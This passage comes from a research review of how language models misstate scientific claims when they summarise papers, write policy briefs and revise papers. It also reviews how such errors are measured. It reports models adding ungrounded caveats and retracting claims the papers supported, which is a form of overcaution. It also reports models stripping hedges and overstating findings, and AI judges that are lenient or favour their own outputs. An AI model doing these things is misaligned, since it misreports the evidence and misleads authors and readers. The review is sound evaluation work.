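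Wu and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise a policy implication that doesn't follow from a paper. Twelve of the 13 models had F1 scores above 90 out of 100, but another model had written the false implications to contradict the paper. Public ownership of carbon removal doesn't contradict the finding about windfall profits, but it needs more evidence than the finding provides. A model could do very well on this test without being able to notice that problem.

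Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on 639 examples of briefs or similar policy documents, which helped some more than others. The average score for writing policy implications rose from 68 to 83 for Llama 3.1 8B but fell slightly, from 89 to 87, for Gemma 3 27B.

### Recommendations from inspection reports

Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, tested a related task with reports on public services instead of scientific papers. They collected 110 UK and US reports about care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children. Two people read each report and extracted passages of evidence and the recommendations based on them. The researchers then gave the evidence to GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3 8B and asked each model to write its own recommendation.

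Public policy experts rated a sample of GPT-4o's recommendations. When the prompt contained no worked example, the recommendations averaged between 2.79 and 2.86 out of 3 for relevance to the evidence, depending on the type of report. The experts considered about 60% of the recommendations actionable, meaning an agency could put them into practice.

Edwards and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that GPT-4o invented little, though they did not measure invention directly. High relevance is weak evidence of this, and even weaker evidence about causal gaps. For example, if inspectors find that a care home keeps poor records, "train staff in record-keeping" is a relevant and practical recommendation, even if their report contains nothing to show that training would improve the records.

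The human recommendations can have the same problem. In one printed example, the reviewers of a case wrote that practitioners should have explored a family's relationships more fully, and that a genogram (a detailed family tree) would have helped. The matching recommendation was to produce a seven-minute briefing and some tips on professional curiosity and acting on gut feelings. The printed evidence doesn't show that a short briefing changes how practitioners work, though it may still be a good idea.

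The instructions to the models made such gaps more likely. Experts wrote one of the two prompts, and its outputs scored better than those from the researchers' own prompt on most automatic measures. The experts' prompt asked for a concise recommendation and told the model to leave out "context or rationale". A model that follows this instruction will give its advice without the reasoning, even if it could have explained every step. The resulting text is shorter but worse for readers who want to check the recommendation.

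### Dropped reasoning and repeated gaps

A reader who finds a causal gap in a generated text can't tell from the text alone whether it came from the model or the paper. The model may have left out reasoning that the reader can find in the paper. Or the authors may have made a recommendation without justifying it, and the model repeated it. If the error is inherited in this way, checking the paper will only confirm that the authors made the same recommendation.

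Researchers can detect reasoning steps that a model dropped or added by comparing the generated text with its source. Gemma's brief on fuel subsidies omits the failure rate that the authors gave as a reason for their advice, while the diabetes summary adds a causal verb.

Comparing a generated text with a human-written one does not reveal gaps that the generated text repeats, because the two texts agree. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the original authors' claims were justified. Wu and colleagues treated the authors' briefs as the standard. Edwards and colleagues removed human recommendations that had no supporting evidence in the report and withheld the rest from the models, so the models had no gaps to repeat.

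One set of briefs printed by Wu and colleagues probably repeats a causal gap from its source, a 2020 paper by Thombs and colleagues on drug overdoses. The paper used data from all 50 US states and Washington, DC, between 2006 and 2017. An increase in the share of income going to the poorest fifth of the population was associated with fewer drug-related deaths. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B all recommended redistributing income and controlling opioids more tightly. DeepSeek-V3 introduced the advice with "Our findings suggest", which looks like the paper's own wording, so the models most likely took the recommendation from the paper.

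Redistribution might well reduce overdoses, but the association doesn't establish that it would. The analysis separated changes within states from lasting differences between them, which rules out some other explanations. But when the poorest people in a state earn more, other things may also be improving, such as employment or access to treatment. State averages also can't show whether the people whose incomes rose were the ones who avoided an overdose. None of the printed briefs estimates how many deaths a particular policy would prevent or what it would cost.

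Wu and colleagues nevertheless considered Gemma's brief the best of the three, partly because it linked the findings directly to recommendations that policymakers could act on. An evaluation method that rewards direct links can also reward causal gaps. To notice such a gap, someone has to check the study for evidence of each step from finding to recommendation. A reviewer can check an abstract the same way.

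Papers often contain recommendations that models can repeat. Opocher examined papers published between 2015 and 2025 in five journals of the American Economic Association. Of the 471 empirical papers, 321 (68%) made at least one policy recommendation, for a total of 517. GPT-5.2 coded the papers, and Opocher doesn't report a human check. The count includes implicit recommendations, which suggest an action without openly calling for it and are easy to read into a text. Opocher did not assess whether the evidence justified each recommendation, so it is unknown how many of the 517 were unsupported.

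## Do the newest models still overstate, or do they now qualify too much?

Most of the errors described so far make a claim stronger or broader than it should be. If models routinely made these errors when helping researchers write, hedges such as "may" and "suggests" should have become rarer in published abstracts, and in machine learning they have. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) compared abstracts from before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, using 44,946 papers from four leading conferences. The frequency of ten common hedges fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. With an average abstract length of 177 words, that is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four.

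These figures do not prove that models removed the hedges. Nobody recorded which authors had used a model, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate a change that began in 2022 from one that was already under way. The later group also includes two conferences that are missing from the earlier one. This difference can't explain the whole drop, because hedges also fell at the two conferences with papers from both periods, by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR. But the comparison does not adjust for changes in topic.

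Jang and colleagues note that assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed almost exactly as common. They argue that a change in research norms should have made these words more frequent, so the pattern fits better with models removing hedges. This argument is weak because changing "may improve" to "improves" removes a hedge without adding any word from their assertive list, whether a person or a model makes the change.

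### Trends in other fields

Two larger studies account for earlier trends. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) examined 638,937 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. After November 2022, the trend in hedging shifted downwards in abstracts on AI, statistics and quantitative biology but upwards in medical ones. If models deleted hedges wherever people used them, the trend in medical abstracts should have shifted downwards too.

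The other study, *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026), covers 1.8 million engineering articles. In abstracts, qualifying words were 13.0% less frequent than expected from their earlier trend, while emphatic words such as "clearly" were 20.1% more frequent. In a sample of 12,866 full texts, however, qualifying words did not become noticeably rarer in the body (a change of +2.1%, 95% interval -2.0% to +6.7%). The figure for article bodies is a simple before-and-after comparison, so the two results are not fully comparable.

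Still, words that language models overuse, such as "underscore" and "intricate", roughly doubled in the article bodies, so models probably helped write many of those too. Yet hedges there did not decline. Perhaps authors ask models for different things when they work on an abstract. Cokyasar and Hubarava and Ineichen both stress that their data can't show what caused the changes.

*Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for writing papers with AI under human control, includes a small experiment on hedging. GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2 revised three carefully hedged paragraphs to make them "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". The 45 revisions contained 151 fewer hedges than the originals, or about three fewer per paragraph. When the prompt included rules that tied claims to the evidence, the loss fell to 40 hedges. The experiment shows that models can remove hedges, but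 not how often they do so in real papers, because the researchers wrote the paragraphs for the test using invented data, and the word "compelling" invites stronger claims.

### Caveats that nothing in the source text supports

Some newer models make the opposite change. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, tested 12 models in the autumn of 2026. Eight were OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-6-astra, and the others were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. The models did two tasks:

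- **Rewriting.** Each model revised 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers, all of which first appeared before ChatGPT. It saw one paragraph at a time, with a note on where in the paper it came from, and had to make it hold up under peer review.
- **Writing from an evidence sheet.** For 16 of the papers, another model listed the method, the earlier research, the set-up and all the results, including unfavourable ones, but left out the authors' interpretations. The 12 models then wrote their own paragraphs from this list. The prompt named a top-tier conference but did not mention review.

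The original paragraphs averaged 128 words. They compared the work with earlier research, stated its contributions, analysed results or discussed what the results meant.

An ungrounded qualification is a caveat that nothing in the source text supports. To count them, an LLM coder, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared every sentence with the original paragraph or the evidence sheet. It looked for three kinds of sentence:

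- statements that the results do not show something, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish that ..."
- doubts or limitations that are absent from the source text
- vague restrictions to "the evaluated settings", without naming them

A limitation that the source text itself reports does not count. The rate of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words is

R = 100 × Q ÷ W

where Q is the number of sentences with an ungrounded qualification in all of a model's texts for one task, and W is the total number of words in those texts. In a 128-word paragraph, a rate of 1.30 corresponds to about 1.7 such sentences.

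For the rewriting task, the coder also listed the 482 claims in the original paragraphs and recorded what happened to each. A claim is softened if the rewrite makes it more tentative or limits it to the tested settings. It is retracted if the rewrite states that it is false, unproven or true only in a narrower form.

| Writer | R, rewritten result analysis | R, rewritten discussion | R, result analysis from evidence sheet | R, discussion from evidence sheet | Claims softened in rewriting | Claims retracted in rewriting |
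|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.38 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.30 | 1.32 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
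| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6-astra added an ungrounded qualification to almost every result-analysis paragraph. The authors added about one in all 20 of theirs, a rate of 0.04, which is too few to support a precise comparison such as "over 30 times" as many. GPT-6-astra retracted 38 of the 482 claims, and Claude Opus 5.5 retracted two.

One paper presents ACML, a method for helping software agents communicate, and a paragraph in its discussion states that the results "imply that ACML is a general model". GPT-6-astra wrote instead that the findings "do not establish general applicability". The paper's wording sounds too strong, so withdrawing such a claim is not necessarily a mistake.

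The difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and the newer OpenAI models in the first test doesn't seem to be due only to their reasoning settings. Claude ran without extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before answering, while the OpenAI models used high reasoning effort. But in a later experiment with extended thinking on, Claude retracted 0.2% of claims in response to much the same request, compared with 6.0% for GPT-6-astra.

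The models differed less when they wrote from the evidence sheet. GPT-6-astra still qualified the most, with at least one ungrounded qualification in every discussion paragraph. The authors' own rate of 0.38 for discussions is a misleading comparison because they knew about limitations that were not on the sheet.

The same models can still overstate in other tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did so in long research reports, and GPT-6-astra did so when asked whether a research question was new. A model that adds caveats to an author's paragraph may therefore still omit them when describing other people's research.

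### Which requests trigger the caveats

Liao and colleagues next gave models the same paragraphs with different requests. For every request below except the first, they also told the models that the user was submitting the paper to a top-tier conference. The results are for GPT-6-astra.

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Polish the paragraph for the submission | 11% | 0.0% |
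| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |

No model's polished abstracts contained more ungrounded qualifications than the authors' originals. GPT-6-astra's rate of ungrounded qualifications was 0.39 when the user asked for claims as strong as the evidence warrants, 0.61 for scientific accuracy and 0.77 for peer review. The rate was highest when the prompt mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added qualifications in response to that request.

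The researchers considered whether GPT-6-astra was correcting authors who claimed too much or defending the text against an imagined reviewer. The request to maximise the chance of acceptance had much less effect than the request about reviewers' concerns, so the prospect of criticism seems to matter more than the wish to get published. But a request for accuracy that didn't mention reviewers also led to many retractions. That request did mention a conference submission, which implies review, though the same information had no such effect when the user asked only for polishing.

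Polishing can strengthen claims even when it adds no caveats. The researchers' rates count only added qualifications and weakened claims, so they would not include deleted hedges. In the small experiment in *Paper Pilot*, models removed hedges when asked for more polished and compelling text. An author who wants to keep a claim's original strength has to check whether the model weakened or strengthened it.

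Actual criticism had a larger effect than imagined criticism. In another experiment, each model reviewed the paragraph and then revised it in response to the review. After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 10.8% of the authors' claims, GPT-5.6-sol 18.3% and GPT-6-astra 25.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 also added qualifications but retracted only 1.2%. In one case, the authors had written that their network "has better stability properties", and the revision read "we therefore do not claim" that it does.

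The instructions did not allow the models to add experiments, results, analyses or citations, so when the review pointed out missing evidence, they could do little except concede the point, whereas a human author could run the missing experiment. After three rounds of review, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. Three rounds of polishing made them slightly shorter.

### Why this does not reverse the 2025 finding

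Peters and Chin-Yee found in 2025 that telling models to avoid inaccuracies made their summaries more likely to contain broad claims. A year later, a request for accuracy made models retreat from claims. It would be easy to conclude that models have swung from one extreme to the other, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison:

- **Task.** The 2025 models summarised published texts, while the 2026 models revised single paragraphs for submission.
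- **Meaning of accuracy.** An accurate summary is one that is faithful to its source text. A request to make an author's paragraph "scientifically accurate" is about whether the evidence supports the claims, so it gives the model a reason to change them.
- **Models.** The 2025 request went to models such as GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The 2026 request went to GPT-5.5, GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5. No model received both.
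- **Measure.** The 2025 study counted generics, present-tense results and advice, while the 2026 study counted caveats and weakened claims. A sentence such as "The method is effective in the evaluated settings" could count as too broad in the first and as an ungrounded qualification in the second.
- **Field.** The 2025 texts came from medical and multidisciplinary journals, and the 2026 paragraphs came from computer science.

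The increase in caveats across OpenAI's versions is better evidence of change over time, because those models did the same task with the same paragraphs. But the oldest models used different reasoning settings from the rest.

### Was the caution deserved?

GPT-6-astra saw only one paragraph of each paper, so it could not check most claims against the results. To find out whether its caution was justified anyway, two PhD students in computer science independently compared its rewrites with the full papers. They used the rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, which had the most retractions. (An LLM judge that saw only the evidence sheets proved too unreliable for this.)

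The students examined 58 claims, including all 46 that the LLM coder had marked as retracted. Both found that GPT-6-astra had changed 48 of the 58. They agreed that 28 of these changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. For the other 10, they either disagreed or gave some other verdict.

| What both students concluded about the original claim | Changes | Both judged the change warranted | Both judged it unnecessary |
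|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated or contradicted by the paper | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Supported by the paper | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| An explanation that the results neither confirm nor refute | 15 | 6 | 4 |

The clear results in the first two rows are nearly true by definition, because someone who has just decided that a claim is overstated will naturally approve of weakening it. The more useful finding is that 20 of the 48 changed claims were overstated in the first place, even though all 20 papers had passed peer review.

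GPT-6-astra was right to withdraw a claim about ALTI, a method that estimates how much each word in a text influences a model's output. The original paragraph suggested that ALTI worked especially well on some datasets because their texts were simpler. GPT-6-astra wrote, in effect, that nobody had separated text length from other differences between the datasets. The full paper confirms this, so the rewrite is closer to the evidence, although it is not faithful to the original paragraph.

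GPT-6-astra made an unnecessary change to one paper's conclusion that plain-language summaries of research in the journal *eLife* simplify the science more than others do. The model wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". It had not seen the readability scores elsewhere in the paper, which support the original conclusion.

These results cover mainly the most drastic changes. Under the same request, GPT-6-astra softened 33% of all claims and retracted 9.5%, but the sample includes only 12 claims that it kept or softened. That is too few to tell whether most of the softening was justified.

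The added qualifications did less well. The students checked 60 ungrounded ones, 36 by GPT-6-astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both students judged 36 of the 60 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong, and they disagreed on the other 5. A redundant qualification is true but adds nothing for a careful reader, often because the paper had already limited the claim. The 16 warranted ones show that an ungrounded qualification can still be correct, because a limitation may exist even if the model was given no evidence of it.

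So the models qualify too much in many of the added sentences, but not in most of the retractions that the students checked. An abstract has less room than a discussion section for true but unnecessary sentences, and each one takes space from a result.

### Reviewers liked the caveats, but readers did not

Liao and colleagues compared rewrites that addressed reviewers' concerns with versions that the same models had only polished. Two AI reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored each paragraph from 1 to 10. They gave the more qualified rewrites higher overall scores for all four models. The average gain ranged from 0.69 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.29 for GPT-5.5. For GPT-6-astra, soundness scores rose by 1.84 points.

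The two versions differed in more than their caveats, so the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 rewrites. On average, overall scores fell by 0.82 points and soundness scores by 1.12. Scores fell more where Grok had deleted more words, so lost content may explain part of the decline. But overall scores still fell by 0.41 points in the one-third of rewrites that lost the fewest words.

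The AI reviewers' judgments were reasonable, since they were instructed to assess whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph and couldn't see the rest of the paper. Without that context, a claim that the full paper supports may look too strong, and a redundant caveat may look useful. The reviewers complained of too much caution about five times as often in GPT-6-astra's qualified versions as in its polished ones. But even when they made this complaint about a qualified version, they gave it a higher score on average than the polished versions received.

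Four senior PhD students in computer science read 20 of the paragraphs, seeing either GPT-6-astra's polished version or its qualified one.

| Average rating | Polished | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1 to 7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort needed to understand (1 to 7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| How certain the authors seem (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

The students found the qualified versions harder to read, while both AI reviewers rated GPT-6-astra's qualified versions as clearer. The qualified versions seemed less certain, which isn't necessarily bad, since some of the original claims were overstated. The readers answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, but the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference, and four readers are too few to generalize from.

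Researchers who choose between drafts by their AI review scores may end up with caveats that their readers don't need. Training a model to raise those scores could have the same effect. The experiment does not show that OpenAI trained GPT-6-astra this way, and the cause of its behaviour is unknown.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, suggests telling the model to avoid "vague qualifiers" and contrasts of the form "X, not Y" that introduce an alternative the user didn't ask about. This might help, because several of GPT-6-astra's added caveats similarly contrast what the results support with something they do not establish. However, OpenAI offers this as general writing advice, and Liao and colleagues did not test it. Banning all such sentences could also remove warranted caveats. An author can instead check each new caveat against the full results, which the model may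 not have seen.

### How far the results apply

All 20 papers are in computer science, and other fields hedge differently. In the journals Thelwall examined, claims seemed strongest in the formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences. Hedges were nearly universal in most of the journals but less common in one on mathematics and one on electronics. It is unclear whether a model would add fewer hedges to a medical paragraph that already contains several.

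The counts come from an LLM coder. In a test with planted sentences, it recognised 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other sentences. But another language model had written the planted sentences, often with stock phrases such as "does not by itself establish", which probably made them easier to spot. The coder was less reliable on retractions. Of the 58 rewritten claims that the two students checked, both called 18 retracted, while the coder called 46 retracted. Two other language models, tested on a different sample, found more retractions than the coder did. GPT-6-astra had the most retractions under every coder, so its top ranking is more certain than the figure of 7.9%.

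Each model also wrote only one version of each text, so the results don't show how much its caution varies between attempts. The paragraphs came from introductions, results and discussions. The researchers also had the models write abstracts of 150 to 250 words from the evidence sheets but did not analyse them, so it is unknown whether GPT-6-astra adds as many caveats to an abstract.

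## How are unsupported claims measured, and what do the measures miss?

Every measure of unsupported claims compares a generated text with a reference, such as the authors' abstract, the full paper, the trial's results or general knowledge. A measure therefore misses any error that the reference shares with the generated text. The sentence "Treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B" is a good test case because the breast cancer trial's results did not establish it. The verdicts below are based on how each measure works, not on running the software.

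### Word overlap

ROUGE, a family of scores from 2004, counts the words that a generated text shares with a reference text, which for a scientific paper is usually the authors' own abstract. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with or without other words in between. If that series has L words, the generated text has G and the reference has R, the usual score is

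ROUGE-L = 2L ÷ (G + R)

With the authors' sentence as the reference, and ignoring capital letters, four possible conclusions score as follows.

| Generated sentence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| "Treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B" | 1.00 |
| "Treatment A was not as effective as comparator B" | 0.84 |
| "Treatment A was not more effective than comparator B" | 0.63 |
| "The trial did not show a difference in time to progression" | 0.10 |

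The unsupported claim gets a perfect score, and a sentence that means nearly the opposite gets the second-highest. The results fully support only the last sentence, which would score zero if the "a" in "a difference" didn't match the "A" in "treatment A".

Scores for whole abstracts are also hard to interpret. Jang and colleagues had seven models write abstracts from full machine-learning papers. Their scores on ROUGE-L, which counts exact word matches, ranged from 18.1% to 23.8%. DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest model, scored 22.6%, lower than some models about a hundredth of its size, which the researchers attributed to its wordy style. On BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, all seven models scored between 85% and 87%. A single false conclusion would hardly change either score.

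### Entailment

An entailment model is a classifier that reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, "contradiction" if the two can't both be true, and "neutral" otherwise. To check a summary, researchers usually use the source text as the premise and a sentence from the summary as the hypothesis.

The authors' conclusion entails the test sentence, since the two are identical. If the premise is instead the hazard ratio of 0.92 with its interval of 0.74 to 1.14, the correct label is "neutral", because those numbers are consistent with treatment A being somewhat worse but don't show that it is.

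Many overstatements, like this one, go beyond the evidence without contradicting it. A low contradiction rate is therefore a poor measure of how often models overstate. Jang and colleagues found contradictions in at most 0.4% of cases for each of five models, but 4.5% to 10.2% of cases were neutral. Most overstatements would fall into the neutral group, along with harmless additions.

Their check compared each model's abstract with the same model's one-sentence summary of the paper, not with the paper itself. A model that overstated a result in both texts would therefore pass.

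Entailment models and similar tools can also rely on superficial cues. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six automatic measures of faithfulness on summaries of news, conversations and other texts. They also trained a simple classifier to predict human verdicts from surface features such as word overlap. All six measures did worse on the cases where this classifier was confidently wrong.

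With most of the measures, adding a random sentence from the source to an unfaithful summary also often raised its score at least as much as correcting the error did. Two of the measures, MiniCheck and UniEval, often gave a lower score when a sentence was rephrased in the negative without changing its meaning. They might therefore score accurate conclusions about failed trials too low, because those conclusions need phrases such as "did not show".

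### Checking claims one by one

A long summary can be mostly right, so newer methods check its claims separately. FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into single claims. "Safe and effective" becomes two.
2. Some of the methods rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with the drug's name.
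3. The software looks for evidence in a source text, on the web or in both.
4. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. The score is usually the share of claims with support.

Splitting a summary into claims makes a small addition easier to catch, such as the word "safe" in the dulaglutide summary. But the final score gives every claim the same weight, so a summary with nine correct details about a trial's design and one overstated conclusion would score 0.9. VeriScore also discards opinions and hypothetical statements before scoring, which probably removes many recommendations.

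*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used all four methods to compare human summaries with those of five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The source texts came from five datasets, covering Chinese novels, research papers, news stories, conference talks and EU laws. The summaries of research papers were meant for lay readers.

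Human raters also scored summaries of 1,820 of the documents without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale, they rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and useful information. They rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones for coherence, one aspect of fluent writing. The models may have seen the human summaries in training, so the researchers had people write 120 new ones. With these, the human lead in faithfulness grew on every dataset.

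### Source text or outside knowledge

When Liu and colleagues checked individual claims against both the source text and the web, the human summaries again scored higher than the models' summaries, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. When they checked against the source text alone, the human summaries still scored about 0.06 higher on four of the datasets, but on the research papers they scored 0.689, below the models' average of 0.741.

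The human summaries of research papers were news articles, and journalists add background, such as how common a disease is. When a summary is checked against the paper alone, that background counts as unsupported even if it is true. A web search can confirm it, and the human score recovered when web evidence was included. The models stayed closer to the paper, so checking against the paper alone lowered their scores less.

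Both rankings are valid, since checking against the source measures faithfulness and adding the web comes closer to measuring truth. Faithfulness is more useful for abstracts, because readers expect an abstract to report what the study found. A web search may also return the news article itself, or others based on the same press release, and the checker may then count the repetition as confirmation.

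Both versions of the check accept the paper as evidence, so a claim that the paper itself overstates will pass. The test sentence shows that the result of the check depends heavily on the reference used.

| Reference | What it contains | Verdict on "at least as effective" |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' conclusion | The same claim | Pass |
| The results section of the authors' abstract | "As effective as comparator B", followed by the hazard ratio | Probably a pass |
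| Outside knowledge, if the checker knows the drugs' names | The later pooled analysis, which supported non-inferiority | Pass |
| The trial's numbers | A hazard ratio of 0.92, an interval of 0.74 to 1.14 and no stated margin | Fail |

Whether a measure can detect inherited errors therefore depends on the choice of reference, and better software can't make up for the wrong one. The second row shows how checking conclusions against results can mislead. This abstract's results section already included interpretation, so a careful check needs the numbers and the planned analysis, not the sentences around them.

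Checking by hand can also miss unsupported claims, because a claim that is too broad is harder to notice than a wrong number. Liu and colleagues asked the five models for abstracts of their own paper and found eight errors, at least one from each model. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong number of linguistic measures, and Gemini reversed a finding about which scores rise when models judge themselves. Their list doesn't include Claude's claim that model outputs "are preferred in coherence and conciseness", although the difference in conciseness in the human ratings was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

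### Grading the wording

"Effective" counts as causal wording on the four-level scale of claim strength. A coder who compares the test sentence with the authors' conclusion therefore gives both the top grade and finds no exaggeration.

Comparing the grade with the study's design doesn't catch this mistake, because the trial was randomised and could support a causal claim. The sentence would also pass Peters and Chin-Yee's coding of broad claims, because it is in the past tense and gives no advice. The mistake concerns the uncertainty of the result, which neither scheme grades.

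In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compare the wording of a paper's claims with the evidence in the paper. They argue that abstracts are a poor reference because they can be overstated too. Eight language models picked out 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers, found related passages, tables and figures in the rest of each paper, and scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The models also scored the claims with access to peer reviewers' comments, which made the scores slightly harsher on average.

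In a demonstration, the researchers changed the wording of a claim but kept the evidence the same. A version with "we formally prove" scored 0.85 because the paper contained experiments but no proof. A weaker version that began "our observations suggest" scored 0.1.

This approach can in principle detect errors that the authors made. But the models could choose evidence from a paper's analysis and conclusions, which may repeat the overstated claim. Other models also reproduced the scores only moderately well. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, GPT-5 Mini reached 0.49 and a smaller model the researchers trained for the task reached 0.58.

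### Comparing paired sources

Yun and colleagues compared summaries of abstracts containing spin with summaries of the same abstracts edited to remove it. A summary of the original breast cancer abstract might contain the test sentence, while a summary of the edited version would more likely say that treatment A was not more effective. The edited abstracts were all within 25 words of the originals in length, so length is unlikely to explain much of the gap in ratings between the two summaries.

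This method can detect inherited errors even if the judge has no information about the trial. It can miss introduced errors, because the effect of an unsupported claim cancels out if the model adds the same claim to both summaries.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge can make any of these comparisons, depending on its instructions and the texts it receives. In MedConclusion, the judge received only the authors' conclusion and the model's, so it would have passed the test sentence. A judge that also had the trial's numbers would have a better chance of flagging it, but would have to detect that the margin is missing. The median time to progression, which was 5.4 months on treatment A and 3.4 months on comparator B, might also mislead it.

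GPT-4o Mini, used as an LLM judge, was the most reliable of the six measures that Ramprasad and Wallace tested. Padding and rewording hardly affected its scores, but it sometimes relied on what it had learned in training instead of the source. When the researchers gave it Wikipedia articles altered to include false statements, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a false but supported one in 3.1% of cases. With accurate articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases. A judge that had learned fulvestrant's reputation in training could make the same kind of mistake.

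LLM judges can also favour their own writing. Liu and colleagues found that human summaries scored 0.49 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's for faithfulness when Claude's ratings of its own summaries were excluded, but only 0.26 points higher when those ratings were included.

The most worrying bias in LLM judges is leniency. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims from AI-written reports against the sources the reports cited. They agreed with an LLM judge 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, or about 21 of the 80 claims, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher did not. Agreement rose to 75% when claims from one system, which were often unclearly worded, were excluded. If LLM judges are similarly lenient with abstracts, error rates based on their judgments will be too low.

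### Kappa

A percentage of agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Two people who each call nearly every sentence fine will agree most of the time even if they never flag the same one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference, as in Liao and colleagues' study of added caveats. Two LLM coders agreed on whether a sentence contained an ungrounded qualification in about 97.2% of cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.66. These figures imply that the coders would agree on about 91.8% of sentences by chance, as they would if each flagged roughly one sentence in 23. Their actual agreement was 5.4 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 8.2, which gives the kappa of 0.66.

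In *Sci-Surf*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system of the same name that recommends computer science papers and writes blog-style digests of them. A DeepSeek model compared 1,000 digests with the full papers and listed unsupported or inconsistent statements. Three users then checked 90 digests by the same rules. After correction for chance, agreement between the model and the users was lower here. Kappa was 0.45, a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

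Guo and colleagues call the detector a reasonably reliable stand-in for human evaluation, which is fair for comparing systems that differ a lot. The detector found an average of 0.22 serious errors per digest by Gemini 2.5 Flash and more than 2 per digest by two Qwen models. Its moderate agreement with human evaluation is probably enough to trust that order, but it is not enough to trust the verdict on a particular digest.

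People also disagree with each other, particularly about partial support. Jang and colleagues had two annotators check 223 generated statements of papers' contributions against the papers. Neither found a statement that was entirely unsupported, and on average they called 91.7% fully supported, but the kappa for their agreement was 0.50. They disagreed only about whether support was full or partial, which is the judgment needed to identify a mild overstatement. Although they rated few statements as partly supported, on average they found at least one for a third of the papers.

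James and colleagues' overstatement scores agreed with those of two human raters at 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also works for graded ratings. Each rater scored only 30 claims, so that figure is rough.

### A judge that failed on the label that mattered

An overall agreement figure can hide a judge's failure on one label. Liao and colleagues used an LLM judge to label all 482 of the authors' claims from the evidence sheets. Two PhD students then labelled 40 of them from the same information.

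| The judge's label | Claims checked | Both students agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 12 | 9 |
| Overstated or contradicted | 12 | 0 |
| An explanation that the results neither confirm nor refute | 8 | 4 |
| Not covered by the sheet | 8 | 4 |

The judge was fairly good at recognising supported claims, but its "overstated" labels were useless. Missing information doesn't explain this, because the students had the same sheets as the judge. The students agreed with each other on 30 of the 40 claims, but each agreed with the judge on only about half.

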